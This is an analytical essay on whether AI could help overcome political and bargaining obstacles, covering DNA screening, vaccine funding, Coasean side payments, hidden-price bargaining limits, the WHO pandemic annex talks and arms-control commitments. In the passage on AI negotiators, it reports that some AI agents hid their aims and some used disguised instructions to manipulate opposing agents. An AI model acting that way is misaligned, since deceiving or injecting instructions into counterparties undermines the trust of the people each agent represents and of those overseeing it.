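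New power stations also need a connection to the grid. By the end of 2024, developers in the United States had built only 13% of the capacity for which they requested a connection between 2000 and 2019. Many of those requests were speculative, but the wait has also grown, from under two years for plants built in the early 2000s to more than four for recent ones. Part of the delay arises because engineers must work out how each plant would affect the network, and they often have to start again when another developer drops out. An AI could do this analysis much faster, but the new power lines would still need the consent of landowners and several levels of government. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get its permits.

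Neighbours can stop a project that would save money for everyone else. From 2015 to 2024, planning rules in England let a few local objectors block an onshore wind farm, and developers built almost none, although wind was among the cheapest sources of power. A new government removed the rules within days of taking office in July 2024, without any drop in the price of turbines.

Established companies can also use the law to protect themselves. In Ohio, the power company FirstEnergy and its affiliates secretly gave about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the state House. In 2019 he pushed through a law that subsidised nuclear and coal plants and weakened the state's target for renewable energy. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but parts of the law remained in force after he left office.

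Once a cheap technology has spread, the people who benefit from it have enough at stake to defend it. This happened in Texas, which produces more wind power than any other state, mainly because it has strong winds, plenty of land and quick connections to the grid. In 2025 its Senate passed three bills that would have held back wind and solar power. Business groups and landowners who earned rent from the turbines opposed the bills, and all three failed in the House.

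### Protection without a private buyer

The owner of a solar panel gets the electricity it produces, but a laboratory that orders synthetic DNA from a company that screens its orders gets the same DNA it would get from one that doesn't. If screening adds $2 to a $200 order, a customer who cares only about price will choose the supplier that doesn't screen. If AI cuts the cost of screening to two cents, that customer has almost no reason to avoid it but still no reason to ask for it.

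At least two non-profit organisations, SecureDNA and IBBIS, already give screening software away. Suppliers still have to pay staff to investigate suspicious orders and check customers, and they risk losing buyers who dislike delays. AI could reduce the staff costs considerably. This would make the most difference to suppliers that want to screen but can't afford to, and the least to those that see careful checks as a competitive disadvantage.

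Many suppliers screen orders without being legally required to. The industry consortium formed in 2009 has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. Suppliers' concern for their reputation, and for what their product could do, evidently has some influence. But voluntary screening has gaps. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Defenders of the industry replied that the order came from a legitimate organisation, so a check on the customer would have found nothing wrong.

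The law still leaves most screening to the suppliers. In the United States, the new federal policy covers only buyers who take federal research money. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must still approve.

A company that develops a vaccine against a future pandemic has no customers except governments and charities, because other people will pay for one only once the virus is spreading. Vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a piece of the virus, are especially useful because developers can redesign them quickly. In 2020, Moderna gave its first volunteer a COVID-19 vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

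On 5 August 2025, the US health department announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and that the money would go to other types of vaccine. Protection against infection does fade within months, but most experts objected that the COVID-19 vaccines had prevented a great many deaths and that no other type could be ready as fast. In late May, the department had already cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

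The technology's main customer had changed its mind, even though the technology had not become worse or more expensive, and no private demand could make up for the loss. A lower price would still have helped by letting smaller funders step in. In December 2025 CEPI, an international foundation that finances vaccines, offered Moderna up to $54 million to continue with the bird flu vaccine. If AI made development ten times cheaper, a few foundations might be able to keep a collection of such vaccines ready without the US government. The costs of trials and spare factories would be the hardest to reduce.

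In arms control, the governments that would have to buy the protection may not want it. An AI might design a cheap sensor that could count another country's warheads without revealing how they work. No company or household would buy one, and a government that preferred to keep its arsenal secret would refuse it however little it cost. The nuclear test ban treaty already has a good monitoring network but has not come into force. Cheaper technology can also add to the danger, since the advances that make sensors cheaper may do the same for drones.

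### A rule for sorting cases

A cheaper technology is more likely to spread without a political decision if the people who have to adopt it profit from doing so, no organised group loses out, and it needs no public money or permission.

| Measure | Pays the adopter? | Organised loser? | Public money or permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Yes, once they cost less to own | Oil companies and some carmakers | Chargers and import rules |
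| DNA screening | No | Suppliers that don't screen | A law, to cover every supplier |
| Clean indoor air | Some employers, but rarely schools | None, unless a law makes landlords pay | Money for public buildings |

Cheaper batteries should continue to spread electric cars, but those who lose out may get the government to keep out the cheapest models. In China, BYD sells a small electric car for less than $10,000. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, partly to protect its own carmakers and partly because it objected to Chinese subsidies.

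DNA screening fails the first question, and a lower price can't change that. But the opposition is weak, and the law would cost little. AI could help by removing the remaining practical objections, though Congress would still have to act.

Clean indoor air is harder to classify. Filters, better ventilation and certain ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne viruses, including ones that nobody has identified yet. Suppose filters for an office of 20 people cost $1,000 a year and cut each worker's sick leave by half a day. If a day's absence costs the employer $250, the filters save $2,500, so the employer should buy them without being asked. Researchers have run few good trials in real buildings, so the true saving is uncertain. Better evidence might persuade many employers, and an AI could help design the trials and analyse the results.

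A landlord doesn't profit from the same filters unless tenants will pay more rent for cleaner air, because the savings from reduced sick leave go to the tenants. A school may save a little on substitute teachers, but most of the benefit goes to the pupils, their families and the people they would otherwise have infected. AI could make filters easier for a school to afford by halving their price, but whoever controls the budget would still have to choose them over books or repairs.

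## AI-designed side payments and package deals

A landlord who gains nothing from cleaner air will install filters if the tenant pays enough. Say the filters cost the landlord $1,000 a year and save the tenant $2,500 in sick leave. If the tenant pays $1,500 a year in extra rent, the landlord is $500 better off and the tenant $1,000. The extra rent is a side payment, a benefit that one party gives another for accepting a measure that would otherwise leave the recipient worse off.

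The economist Ronald Coase generalized from deals like this in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). When a measure does more good than harm, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. So if bargaining cost nothing, people would adopt every such measure, and the law would only determine who paid. If the tenant had a legal right to clean air, the landlord would buy filters for $1,000 rather than pay the tenant at least $2,500 to give up the right. The tenant would therefore get the filters with or without that right.

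In Olson's example, a measure would cost ten firms a total of $1 billion and bring 100 million people $20 each. If each person paid the firms $12, the firms would end up $200 million ahead and each person would still gain $8. But as Coase knew, bargaining is expensive. Somebody has to find the parties, negotiate with them, and write and enforce the deal. With 100 million people, these transaction costs could easily exceed $8 per person. AI could make most of this work very cheap, which is why some people expect it to make possible deals that politics now blocks.

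### Trading across issues

Parties can also compensate each other without money by combining several issues in one package deal. Suppose country A often detects new viruses and country B makes vaccines.

| | Gain to A | Gain to B |
|---|---|---|
| A shares virus samples at once | −3 | +8 |
| B reserves vaccine doses for A | +9 | −4 |
| Both | +6 | +4 |

A would reject the first measure on its own and B would reject the second, but both gain from the package. If A valued the doses at only 2, the package would leave it 1 worse off. B could then add a side payment of 2, so that A gained 1 and B gained 2 overall.

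People often miss trades like these. In 1996 the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Dennis Hrebec reviewed 32 negotiation experiments in which the two sides wanted the same outcome on some issue. About half the time the negotiators didn't realise it, and about a fifth of the time they settled on something that both liked less. Professional diplomats may do better than these volunteers, but an AI that reliably spotted shared interests would still be useful.

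A single good proposal can matter a great deal. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed in the *New York Times* that the United States buy uranium from Soviet nuclear weapons and use it as fuel in power stations. The American and Russian governments signed a deal in 1993. Over the next 20 years Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States. Russia needed money, American power companies needed fuel, and both governments wanted to keep the material away from thieves. Neff noticed that these interests were already compatible, so he didn't have to change them. It helped that Russia was retiring many of the warheads anyway, so the United States didn't have to pay enough to persuade it to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

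### Bargaining at scale

Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could nearly create Coase's world, in which bargaining has no transaction costs. Under his proposal, everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can bargain with millions of other agents in moments. If someone's child had asthma, their agent would set a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a truck's agent would either pay the residents or choose another route. If a factory's owner wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 neighbours could immediately form a coalition and set a collective price.

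Krier would also put a price on vetoes. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building would have to offer a sum that every homeowner accepts. To stop one owner from holding out for a fortune, each owner would privately state a minimum, and software would turn these into a single offer. People who habitually asked for too much would lose voting weight or pay a fee that rose with the amount they claimed. A group that blocked the building would have to compensate everyone who would have benefited, such as people looking for cheaper homes.

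If it worked, this scheme would remove several obstacles at once. Scattered beneficiaries would have someone to bargain for them, organised losers would receive compensation, and anyone who blocked a measure would have to give something up. Many everyday disputes over noise, traffic and building seem to persist largely because negotiating with everyone affected is impractical.

Krier admits that the scheme can do little about people who intend a catastrophe. Someone who plans to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", he writes, and he leaves such people to the state, which would also have to enforce everyone else's contracts. DNA screening exists to stop such people, but the suppliers, customers and legislators who decide whether to screen mean no harm, and in principle they could bargain over who bears the cost of screening.

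Other researchers published sketches of more modest tools in 2026. An AI facilitator would interview each member of a group of 3 to 300 people separately, summarise their positions, suggest a next step and revise it in response to complaints. In a negotiation, each party's AI delegate would talk to the other delegates through a neutral system, then bring its client a proposal or a decision to make. Contracts could also send disputes to an AI arbitrator, with a right of appeal to a human. People could then make some deals they now avoid because a lawsuit could cost more than the deal is worth.

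The researchers think facilitation is fairly feasible with current models, and they suggest trying automated negotiation on low-stakes matters first. They also warn that the same tools could help companies fix prices or plotters organise a coup. A reader of the sketches also worried that if every mediator runs on the same few models, all of them will fail on the same kinds of conflict.

Easier bargaining may also create problems. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts. But they also expect agents to congest markets with too many offers and make prices harder to understand. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

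### How AI mediators and negotiators have performed

The best-known test of AI mediation dealt with opinions rather than money. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine in *Science*. Small groups of people in Britain privately wrote down their views on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it in response.

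More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's as clearer and fairer. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points, as if four people in 100 had changed sides on an evenly divided question. The human mediators were not professionals, but the language model was also far weaker than today's.

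The experiment shows that an AI can find words that people on both sides will endorse. But unlike people bargaining over money or weapons, the participants gave up nothing by agreeing and had little reason to disguise their views.

In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT invited people from around the world to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Friendly agents did well on every main measure, while domineering ones were especially good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Some agents hid their aims, a familiar problem in bargaining, and some used disguised instructions to manipulate the opposing agent, which is a new one.

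In a small test Anthropic reported in 2026, its Claude models bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, completing 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs, people represented by a stronger model got better terms, but those with a weaker one didn't notice their disadvantage. The test showed that AI agents can already find and close deals with little human help. But the participants were colleagues trading things they were willing to part with, so it is weak evidence about deals between parties who distrust each other.

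The comparison in *Worse Together* suggested that a shared mediator may avoid some of the problems between rival agents. But a mediator has to learn what each side really wants, and each side may gain by misleading it.

### When each side hides its price

Suppose one government (the buyer) wants to pay another (the seller) to close a dangerous laboratory. Closing it would be worth between $0 and $1 billion to the buyer and would cost the seller between $0 and $1 billion. All figures in that range are equally likely, and each government knows only its own. They should make a deal whenever the value to the buyer exceeds the cost to the seller.

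Suppose a mediator asks the buyer for an offer and the seller for a price, and sets the payment halfway between them if the offer is at least as high. Honesty is a mistake here because a buyer who understates the value may lose the deal but will pay less if it goes through. In the best-known solution, the buyer offers two thirds of the true value plus $83 million, and the seller asks for two thirds of the true cost plus $250 million. If the value is $600 million and the cost $400 million, the buyer offers $483 million and the seller asks for $517 million. The laboratory stays open, although closing it would have produced a gain of $200 million.

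With these strategies, the two sides make a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $250 million, a quarter of the range. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism does better on average under these conditions.

If *x* is the amount, in billions of dollars, by which the value exceeds the cost, its probability density is 1 − *x* for *x* between 0 and 1, so small gains are more likely than large ones. If every worthwhile deal happened, the average gain would be the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or $167 million. The best mechanism misses deals that would gain less than $250 million, so the integral runs from 1/4 to 1 and comes to 9/64, or $141 million. That is 27/32 of the possible gain, about 84%. The share is this high, even though the parties make a deal 28% of the time instead of 50%, because the deals they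 miss are the least valuable ones.

Greater intelligence doesn't remove this limit, because the proof already assumes both parties calculate perfectly. Better advisers would help each side work out how much to exaggerate.

### Ways to recover the lost deals

The theorem applies when two self-interested parties bargain once, without outside money. It also requires that each party's valuation of what they are bargaining over be private and unrelated to the other's, and that each party be free to walk away after learning its own valuation. Changing these conditions can recover some or all of the loss.

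An outsider could subsidise the deal. If the buyer's stated value were higher than the seller's stated cost, the mediator would charge the buyer that cost and pay the seller that value. Neither side could improve its own price by lying, so both might as well be honest. In the laboratory example, the buyer would pay $400 million, the seller would receive $600 million, and the outsider would cover the $200 million difference. The subsidy equals the whole gain from the deal, which is a lot to raise. But other countries would also be safer if the laboratory closed, so they might contribute, unless each waited for the others to pay.

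The parties could also agree to the subsidised rule before they know their own figures. Each would then expect to gain $167 million, and the average subsidy would also be $167 million. If each paid half the average subsidy in advance, they could fund it themselves and still expect a net gain. This is a good reason to settle the rules for a pandemic before anyone knows where it will begin or who will invent the vaccine.

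Adding issues can also help. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that parties who face many similar decisions can get close to the full gain if there is a limit on how often each may claim that an issue matters a great deal. A government that exaggerates about one issue then has one fewer claim to use on the others. An AI could keep track of hundreds of issues at once, far more than a human negotiating team. But the method needs many comparable and unrelated issues, and decisions such as whether to ban nuclear tests don't come in large batches. Repeated dealings have a similar benefit, since other governments may not believe one they have caught bluffing before.

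Better analysis might make the secrets less important. If an AI could show that closing the laboratory was worth at least $600 million to the buyer and would cost the seller no more than $500 million, a price of $550 million would suit both, and neither would have to reveal its exact figure. This is a more promising use of AI than trying to get around the theorem, because the parties need only narrow the uncertainty until the range of the buyer's possible values no longer overlaps the range of the seller's possible costs.

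*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines AI delegates that would see both sides' secrets and then forget them, which would address the problem directly. The delegates would need some assurance that each government had shown them its real position and not a version prepared for them. Documents might reveal what a laboratory costs to run, but the lowest offer a minister would accept may not be written down anywhere, and the minister may not even know it until the last night of the talks.

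Private information seems a modest obstacle to a deal between two parties, but it becomes much more serious when a deal needs the consent of many parties.

### Hold-outs

Suppose a new building would earn its developer $1.5 million and harm 100 homeowners. Half of them would lose $5,000 each and the other half $20,000 each, for a total of $1.25 million. The developer's gain exceeds the homeowners' losses, but the developer can't tell which owners would lose $5,000 and which would lose $20,000.

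If every owner has a veto and all receive the same payment, as in Krier's bargaining club, each payment must be $20,000, for a total of $2 million, and the developer would give up. Paying each owner a separate price doesn't solve the problem, because an owner who would lose $5,000 gains $15,000 by claiming to lose $20,000. One false claim adds only 1% to the developer's costs, but if 17 owners do the same, the total passes $1.5 million and the project fails. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that as the number of people with a veto grows, the chance of voluntary agreement on a worthwhile project can fall towards zero.

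An AI would avoid this problem if it could verify each owner's loss, perhaps by checking how much light the building would block. A majority vote would also avoid it, though the outvoted owners could lose money. Krier's fee for absurd demands would discourage exaggeration, but the people most likely to hold out wouldn't join such a scheme voluntarily. A city could impose the fee on homeowners, but no authority could impose it on Russia for blocking rules on autonomous weapons, or on the senator with the deciding vote on a treaty. Krier expects his agents to begin with office thermostats and shared housing, and mentions disputes between states only as a distant possibility.

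The parties that would pay, in turn, have a reason to understate what they would gain. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní, a national park in the Amazon, in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan. Donors could free ride on one another, and some doubted that a later government would keep the promise. High transaction costs don't explain the failure, since Ecuador had announced its price and a UN fund was ready to accept the money. An AI agent for each donor could have made the payment easier without giving any donor a reason to pay instead of leaving it to the others. In 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to end drilling there without any such payment.

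### Who has to pay whom

Coase's argument assumes that someone has already decided who holds the initial right. If countries have a right to emit carbon dioxide, the people harmed by it must pay them to stop, whereas the emitters must pay if people have a right to a stable climate. Willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so Tuvalu could never afford to buy the oil exporters' consent to a charge on shipping, even though it has so much at stake.

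Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash immediately. He describes the initial allocation of rights as a collective choice that agents can't make for people. He would start from existing law and change it through democratic politics, which he thinks AI could improve. Between countries, though, there is often no settled law to start from, so the parties have to argue about who holds the right before they can trade it.

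Paying people to stop doing harm can encourage them to do more. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Some plants could earn more from the credits than from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant and more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. An AI might have spotted the flaw before anyone signed, and it could look for similar ones in new schemes.

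How rights are first assigned also affects whether honest bargaining is possible. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own equal shares in something can divide it efficiently even when each keeps private how much they value it. A partner who doesn't know whether they will end up buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its value. So a capable adviser might recommend shared rights where exclusive rights lead to deadlock, if the parties will agree to share.

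### The pandemic agreement as a test

The negotiations over the WHO Pandemic Agreement resemble the example of countries A and B. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return manufacturers would provide some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO's member governments adopted the agreement at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. But they left the terms of this exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), and the agreement can't open for signature until they finish the annex. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2026) describes this arrangement as uncommon in international law.

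A similar bargain already exists for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples after an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed that countries would share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and that manufacturers who received them would sign contracts to provide vaccines or other benefits. Negotiators reached this deal without AI, although no flu pandemic has tested it yet.

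Under the new agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and reserve the rest "at affordable prices", according to the text quoted in the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula. Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, objects that the commitment is weak because it depends on each manufacturer's nature and capacity.

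Developing countries want more certainty because many of them shared COVID-19 samples promptly and then waited for vaccines. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that more than 80 of them submitted draft contracts in December 2025. They want manufacturers to pay a subscription, share technology and license their products to other producers. The African countries propose a "federated" system, in which national and regional institutions keep control of the data and manufacturers sign a contract with the WHO before they get access.

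The European Union prefers a "hybrid" system that would build on existing laboratories and databases, some of them open to anyone. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the EU and other industrialised countries fear that imposing full obligations on every user from the start would slow research, burden small companies and drive scientists to get their data elsewhere. Critics reply that openness would make the bargain unenforceable, because nobody can follow material or data through an open route to check whether its users owe anything (Munoz Tellez and Syam, 2026, *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System*).

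### Why the talks ran past May 2026

Governments had hoped to approve the annex at the assembly in May 2026 but extended the talks for another year. In *WHA79*, published by Third World Network, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) blame developed countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at the moment of access. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, blames ideology and says the annex is holding the whole agreement hostage. He has also called the demand for advance contracts a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to work. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to.

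Both accounts may be partly right. Tying the agreement to the annex gives developing countries leverage, because richer governments can't have the rest of the text without settling the exchange. It also lets one unresolved dispute hold up everything else, including measures that nobody opposes. An adviser that recommends a package deal should warn its client about this risk.

The assembly has since told the negotiators to develop "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which made a purely voluntary system harder to defend. In July the Africa Group and the EU each presented a full proposal that included binding contracts. After the ninth round ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments plan further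 rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish in time for the assembly in May 2027.

### What a better design could settle

A better-designed contract might settle the dispute over when obligations should start. Developing countries want users to sign before they get access, while the EU doesn't want to burden early research. A contract could satisfy both by having everyone sign at the start but owe nothing until they sell a product. A university that only published a paper would never have to pay, while a large company that sold a vaccine in a pandemic would owe its full share. Small firms could owe less. An AI could draft and test hundreds of versions of this contract and estimate how each would affect research and vaccine supply.

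Some technical questions are already close to settled. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, describes how negotiators in September moved towards a definition of dangerous pathogens that combines a list with criteria for new ones. They also came closer to agreeing that samples and sequences should carry permanent identifiers, so that people could trace their origin. They still disagreed over whether the definition should use "including" or "comprised of", because "comprised of" would set a definite limit on what countries have to share. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* notes that negotiators' better grasp of the technical issues may help them settle the main ones. This supports the optimists, since AI already explains technical issues well.

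Private information probably also causes some of the delay. The EU doesn't know how weak a contract the African countries would accept, and they don't know how strong a contract the EU would accept. A mediator trusted by both sides could privately ask each what it would accept, then tell them whether any deal was possible. But each side would still have a reason to understate how far it would compromise, and a mediator built by an American or Chinese company might have trouble winning everyone's trust.

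### What a better design would leave open

Several disputes are about how much each side gets. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but don't want to promise products in such an emergency. A delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that such countries could not accept a duty to share pathogens without early benefits. A side payment could settle this dispute if someone were willing to fund it. An AI could estimate the right amount, but it could not supply the money or make a finance minister approve the payment.

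Vaccines will also be scarce in the first months of a pandemic, when every dose reserved for the WHO is one that voters in the producing country don't receive. A package deal could ease this conflict by paying for spare factories in advance, so that there would be more doses to divide. Cheaper manufacturing, perhaps designed by AI, would help in the same way. But some people would still have to wait, and governments would have to agree on who.

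Control of the data is harder to trade because the parties disagree about who owns it. Many developing countries regard pathogens found on their territory as theirs and think users need their permission. Scientists have long shared many sequences openly, and supporters of open databases want that to continue. At the ninth round, some delegates argued that manufacturers could get the sequences anyway. According to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026), Pakistan replied that finding data somewhere was not the same as lawful and traceable access. This is a dispute over who holds the initial right, which Coase's bargaining takes as given. The two sides might still compromise on tiered access, with open data for some pathogens and registration for others, but only if both stop treating the matter as one of principle.

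Some of the parties that matter are also absent from the negotiations. The United States, home to Moderna and Pfizer, left the WHO in January 2026. The WHO's assembly can adopt a treaty with a two-thirds vote, so American opposition needn't prevent an annex, but adopting one wouldn't by itself secure vaccines. The WHO could still sign contracts directly with American companies, which might accept them in return for early access to new viruses. Those contracts would be worth less if a government could block exports when its own citizens were waiting for doses.

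## Promises that cannot be enforced

A country that shares samples of a new virus relies on other governments to allow vaccine exports when the pandemic comes. By then it will have handed over the samples and have nothing left to withhold. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break its promise. It can arise even when each side knows everything about the other, unlike the failures that occur when a buyer and a seller hide the prices they would accept.

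### Why countries fight over something they could divide

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments fight. War is costly, so some division of what is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his answers is that governments hide their strength and resolve to bargain better. The other is that the division may depend on a promise that one of them won't keep.

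Suppose a territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year. Country B has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but its rival A is growing fast, and next year B's chance will be only 30%. The winner of a war takes the whole yield from then on, and each side loses 20 by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 120 (0.7 × 200 − 20) and A can expect 40. A peaceful split that gave B 130 and A 70 over the two years would leave both better off.

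But B can collect at most 100 this year, so to prevent a war A would have to leave it another 30 next year. By then B could expect only 10 from a war (0.3 × 100 − 20), so A could offer 10 and B would have to accept. Peace is therefore worth at most 110 to B, and B attacks now to avoid having to accept next year's offer, not because it fears that A will attack. Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods, but the logic is the same.

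Neither country has made a mistake. A better adviser could only confirm B's figures. If B hadn't noticed how fast A was growing, the adviser would have given B a reason to attack.

German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing military power. Russia could in principle have promised to hold back in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, even leaving aside the difficulty of monitoring it. He doesn't claim this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

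A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a peaceful bargain. If the attacker has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and loses 10 by fighting, each side needs at least 70 from peace to hold back. Together they need 140, but there is only 100 to share. Repeated dealings can discourage free riding, but they don't help here, because the victim of a surprise attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon considers such extreme cases rare, and thinks smaller advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. Powell (2006) argued that preventive wars and surprise attacks share the same mechanism, a rapid shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence, which could shift power faster than any army has.

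One remedy is to change the balance of power. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

### Promises made by people in power

In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why there is no political version of Coase's theorem. The people bargaining in Coase's theorem can rely on a court to enforce their deal. No court can enforce a government's promises in the same way, so whoever holds power can agree to a deal and later break it.

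Suppose a ruler's monopolies earn him 10 a year and cost everyone else 30. The citizens could offer him 15 a year to give up the monopolies, and both sides would gain. But neither side can make a promise that the other can rely on. If the ruler stays in power, he can take the money and bring the monopolies back. If he gives up power as well, the citizens no longer have a reason to pay him.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this reasoning in *The Political Coase Theorem* with a laboratory bargaining game. Players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them required redistributing political power. Players with little ability to commit still cooperated more than the theory predicted, so an unenforceable promise can have some value. But only large improvements in the ability to commit significantly improved outcomes.

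### Ten payments for a coal plant

Suppose a government offers a coal region ten yearly payments of 10 to close a plant worth 60. The first payment is certain. After that, there is a 20% chance each year that a new government or a budget crisis ends the payments for good. The second payment is worth 8 on average, the third 6.4 and the tenth 1.3. The promised 100 is worth about 45 in total, which is less than the plant is worth, so the region rationally refuses.

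An AI could estimate the risk more accurately. If the payments had a 90% chance of surviving each year, the offer would be worth 65, and a region that had been too suspicious should accept it. But if the chance is 80%, better advice only makes the reason for refusing clearer. It would also discourage a region that had counted on receiving the full 100.

The government could raise its offer to 13.5 a year, which would be worth just over 60 at the same odds. But larger payments are more tempting to cancel. If that lowered their yearly chance of survival to 75%, the offer would be worth only about 51.

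Germany made its payments harder to cancel. A 2020 law requires coal power to end by 2038, and in 2021 the government signed a contract with the companies that mine and burn lignite (brown coal). The government promised €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, and the companies gave up their right to sue over the closures. A separate law provides up to €40 billion for the mining regions. The contract has outlasted two changes of government. When RWE agreed in 2022 to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, its compensation stayed the same.

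Critics thought Germany was paying too much, because rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway. A contract that binds later governments can also commit them to overpaying.

Legal enforcement works only if governments obey rulings against them. Spain guaranteed solar power investors high prices for 25 years but cut those prices after the financial crisis. International arbitrators have awarded the investors more than €1 billion, but Spain has refused to pay most of it, arguing that EU law forbids the payments.

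### American exits from Paris and the WHO

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. It has also given notice twice that it would leave the WHO. President Trump first gave notice in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it before it took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the country's right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current year. The United States left with about $260 million unpaid, and the WHO has no way to collect it.

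The United States broke no rule by leaving the Paris Agreement, since members may withdraw on a year's notice. It also paid only $2 billion of the $6 billion that Obama and Biden together pledged to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The Trump administration cancelled the rest in 2025. A country that had planned around the full amount was in much the same position as the coal region.

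Elections caused these reversals, not new findings about disease or the climate. An AI could have warned other governments about the risk, but anyone could already see it by reading the Republican platform. Most other members stayed in both bodies, so one country's unreliability doesn't necessarily make the rest stop cooperating.

### The end of New START

No court could have enforced the New START nuclear arms treaty, yet Russia and the United States largely kept to its limits for 15 years. Each could see roughly what the other was doing and could match it. Submarines also made a first strike less tempting, because they would have survived to retaliate.

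Checks on compliance with New START ended while its limits were still in force. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation, largely over American support for Ukraine, and stopped sharing data. The United States then stopped sharing its data too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that later American assessments found no large breach, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024.

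In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, without inspections. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia then said it would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials want a new agreement that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

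Either country could abandon restraint fairly quickly. The United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons for its bombers and could load many of them within days or weeks. Adding warheads to its submarines would take many months, and refilling 50 empty missile silos several years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. The Federation of American Scientists, however, had expected reopening the unused launch tubes to take months, if not years.

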